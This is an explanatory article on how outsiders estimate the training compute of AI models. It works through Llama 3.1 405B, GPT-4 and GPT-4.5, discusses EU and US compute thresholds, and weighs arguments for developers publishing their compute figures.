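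Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, make the warning less reliable. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek's published figures for the underlying model, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a third of the EU threshold. The company said the additional reasoning training cost $294,000, compared with about $6 million for the underlying model. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. The EU's documentation form has an entry for compute during use, but the Act sets no threshold for it.

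A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold despite requests from experts and governments. France and Germany had wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026, according to an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026).

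Raising the threshold would reduce what regulators know about compute, because fewer providers would have to notify the Commission and the exemption from documentation would extend to larger open-source models.

Hooker prefers a threshold that changes with the field, and later forecasts support her. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They expect a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer could apply that rule only if it knew how much compute the largest run had used, so either the leading company or a regulator would have to publish the figure.

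## How well can outsiders estimate the missing figures?

If a developer publishes a model's size, training data and hardware, outsiders can estimate the model's training compute to within about 25%. The leading closed developers publish none of these. Estimates for their models can be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, and many of the newest models have no estimate.

Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models from 1950 to the present, according to its page *AI scaling*. When a developer reports a total, Epoch AI records it. When a developer doesn't, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations from the model's size and training data. If it can't, it estimates the total from the hardware, the cost or the model's test scores. Its totals include the compute used to train any base model the developer built on, while the Index's criteria don't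 specify whether to include it.

### Counting the operations

The first method is the rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the 6 comes from. To process a token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a sum, so this forward pass takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error, takes about four. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that it takes about twice as many operations because it makes two calculations at each layer, one for the layer's parameters and one for its inputs. If the developer trains on the same data several times, the token count includes every repetition.

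The rule assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token, but many recent models are sparse. These are usually mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token, so the calculation should include only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, describes Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. It trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 13 × 10^9 × 17 × 10^12, or 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters by mistake would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 31 times as much and well above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

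### Counting the chips

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation. Epoch AI prefers to count operations because developers often don't report utilisation, so outsiders have to guess it. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%.

The estimator also needs to know the number format used in training. According to Nvidia, its H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a small medical model trained on one chip for a week. Its developers didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic, and this alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

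### A test on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good test because Meta published its total training compute and the inputs for both methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The model card for the whole Llama 3.1 family (Meta, *Llama 3.1 8B*) gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time.

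| Method | Assumptions | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's reported figure | | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Operations | 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Operations, including attention | Nvidia's count per token | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | Meta's utilisation of 38–43% | 4.2–4.7 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, allowing for stoppages | 41% utilisation for 90% of the time | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, utilisation unknown | Epoch AI's typical 30–50% | 3.3–5.5 × 10^25 |

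The first method matches Meta's figure, but this is weak confirmation because Meta probably used the same formula. The hardware method is more independent and gives an estimate 10–24% higher.

Part of the gap arises because the formula leaves out attention, the mechanism language models use to relate each token to others in the text. The computation attention requires grows with the length of the text as well as the size of the model. Nvidia's count for Llama 3.1 405B, which includes attention, is 2.65 × 10^12 operations per token for passages of 8,192 tokens. The formula gives 2.43 × 10^12, about 8% less.

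Stoppages probably explain much of the rest. The Llama Team recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, most of them unexpected, and says useful training took more than 90% of the elapsed time. The utilisation rates seem to describe the chips' speed while training was under way. If the 30.84 million hours include the stoppages, multiplying all the hours by that speed overestimates the compute.

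With both corrections, the two methods agree on about 4.1 × 10^25. The agreement is partly luck, because Meta gives 90% only as a lower limit and doesn't say exactly which hours it counted. It also doesn't make clear whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include a later stage of training on long texts, which used about 800 billion. If they don't, that stage would add at least 5%.

An outsider without Meta's utilisation rates could have made a less accurate estimate. Nvidia reached about 54% utilisation when it ran the same model design on 2,304 chips, but Meta used up to 16,384, and larger clusters tend to be less efficient. Applying Nvidia's rate to Meta's chip-hours gives 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP, over 50% more than Meta reported. Even so, all these estimates put the model above the EU's threshold and below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's and New York's laws.

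### Working back from scores and prices

If a developer keeps the inputs to both methods secret, Epoch AI may infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models for which both are available. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score. It repeats this for many benchmarks, checks that the estimates stay similar when it leaves some scores out, and combines the estimates with anything it knows about the developer's hardware.

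This method assumes that the new model uses compute about as efficiently as the models on the curve. A developer with better methods needs less compute for the same score, so the curve will overestimate its compute. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues found, a curve based on models a year older would overstate the total almost threefold. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or better.

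Outsiders can also estimate compute from training costs. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI based its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on its estimates for Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic's recent statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP is a rare check on such estimates, but it doesn't cover Opus 4, which came out in 2025.

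### GPT-4 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI has published neither set of inputs for GPT-4, so nobody outside the company can repeat the Llama calculation for it. Epoch AI puts the total at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, using secondhand reports to estimate the hardware and the training time. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the time as 90 to 100 days. The best-known outside account of the model, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), is a newsletter article behind a paywall. Any error in the secondhand reports would carry over into the estimate, and only OpenAI could correct it.

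Physical evidence can sometimes help. To estimate GPT-4.5's training compute, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, among other sources. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and that the training run lasted 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the two low estimates give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the two high ones give 5.6 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 therefore almost certainly passed the EU's threshold if Epoch AI identified the right cluster, and it probably passed 10^26 FLOP as well.

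### How large the errors can be

Epoch AI grades each record by its uncertainty. The last column of this table applies each grade to an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Grade | Margin of error | Typical evidence | Range for an estimate of 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | Developer's own technical details | 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | A detailed leak, or an engineer's remarks on a podcast | 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 |
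| Speculative | Factor of about 30 | Comparison with similar models | 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^27 |

The margins are 90% intervals, so one in ten true values should fall outside them. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative record. A record's grade reflects the least certain of three numbers (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute estimate may be better than the grade suggests.

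A Speculative estimate of 5 × 10^25 is too imprecise to show whether a model passes 10^25 or 10^26, because its range includes both thresholds. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the model has about a 78% chance of being above 10^25 and a 37% chance of being above 10^26. Those odds may be good enough for studying trends across hundreds of models, but they are weak evidence that a particular company has broken the law. A Speculative estimate would have to be at least 3 × 10^26 for its whole range to lie above 10^25.

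### The models without an estimate

Our World in Data, an Oxford-based research publication, charts Epoch AI's training compute figures for notable models, such as those that improved on the state of the art, were highly cited or cost over $1 million to train. Its *Notable AI models* separates the totals developers reported from those Epoch AI estimated. In December 2026, three of its staff called on AI companies to publish their training compute. One of them, Ritchie (2026), notes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of the notable models are missing from the chart because they lack even an estimate. The missing ones are mostly frontier models. In a separate timeline of the leading models, none has a total reported by its developer, and almost all of those from the past year also lack an estimate.

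This seems to conflict with Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field that is separate from the transparency index. It says training compute "can be estimated independently" and has continued to rise. But the survey takes its compute figures from the same Epoch AI database, as it stood in February 2026. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive models, and an independent estimate needs these numbers. The survey acknowledges that it can't fully substantiate its recent comparison of US and Chinese models, because the US developers haven't reported their compute.

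The remark is true of models like Llama 3.1 405B, but much less true of the leading closed models. The gaps may also distort the trend. If the missing models include the largest training runs, a chart of the rest will understate how fast compute has grown.

### Why estimation has become harder

Secrecy about model size affects the first method most, because an outsider who learned the number of tokens still couldn't calculate training compute without the number of active parameters. Guessing that number is harder for a sparse model, because even a correctly leaked total parameter count can be far larger than the active count. In Trinity Large, it is 31 times larger.

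Reinforcement learning adds a second problem. The formula fit Llama 3.1 405B well because Meta chose a dense design, in which every parameter is active, and avoided the more complex forms of reinforcement learning. When a developer uses reinforcement learning heavily, generating answers adds about two operations per parameter for each token, on top of the six for training on it. An outsider would need to know how many tokens the model generated, including those in discarded answers, and few developers publish this.

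The other methods also become less accurate. Chips usually run at lower utilisation when they generate text, because they spend more time fetching data from memory, so the typical range of 30–50% may be too high for this stage. Reinforcement learning can raise benchmark scores a great deal for relatively little compute, so a curve based on older models would greatly overestimate the new model's pre-training compute.

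Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have guessed that GPT-5 took more.

### The case for publishing, and an objection

Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argue that the public needs compute figures to understand what is driving AI progress. Developers can improve their models by using more compute or by finding better methods. Growth in compute depends on chip factories, power plants and data centres, which take years to build and which governments and local communities can obstruct. Better methods face few such limits. If most progress has come from compute, it may slow when these facilities become scarce, but if most has come from better methods, AI could keep improving quickly and leave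 governments little time to react. Ritchie and colleagues compare this with the Industrial Revolution, when growth from longer working hours would soon have reached a limit but growth from better machines did not.

Suppose a developer reports using five times as much compute for its new model as for its previous one, but would have needed ten times as much to reach the same performance with its old methods. Better methods then account for the remaining factor of two. If outsiders had only an estimate that could be off by a factor of 30, they couldn't tell whether methods had contributed a great deal or nothing. Estimates from benchmarks can't help here because they are based on an assumed relationship between compute and performance, and Epoch AI itself advises researchers to exclude them from studies of that relationship.

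However, the compute of the final run would give only part of the answer, because developers find better methods largely by running experiments, which also take compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so it thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Someone who saw only the final runs might credit the improvement to know-how alone and miss the growing compute behind it. The Index's indicator for compute including R&D would therefore be at least as useful for this purpose as the one for the final run.

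The authors also argue that companies could easily publish the numbers because they already have them. This is plausible for any company that sells a large model in the EU, because it has to calculate the total for the regulator.

Kevin Lacker, commenting on Ritchie's article, objects that companies count FLOP inconsistently and that a FLOP on an older Nvidia chip is not worth the same as one on a newer system. He is right that companies count differently. Some software treats a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and some as two, which can halve or double a total, and the rules on synthetic data and teacher models can matter even more. But many of these differences are around a factor of two, far smaller than the error in a Speculative estimate. A reader can also correct for them if the developer describes its method, as the Index has required since 2025.

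The point about chips is weaker, because an addition or multiplication is the same on any chip if the number format is the same. However, newer chips can also use less precise formats. Epoch AI does not adjust for precision, so its estimates have this problem too. A developer could solve it by stating the format along with the total.
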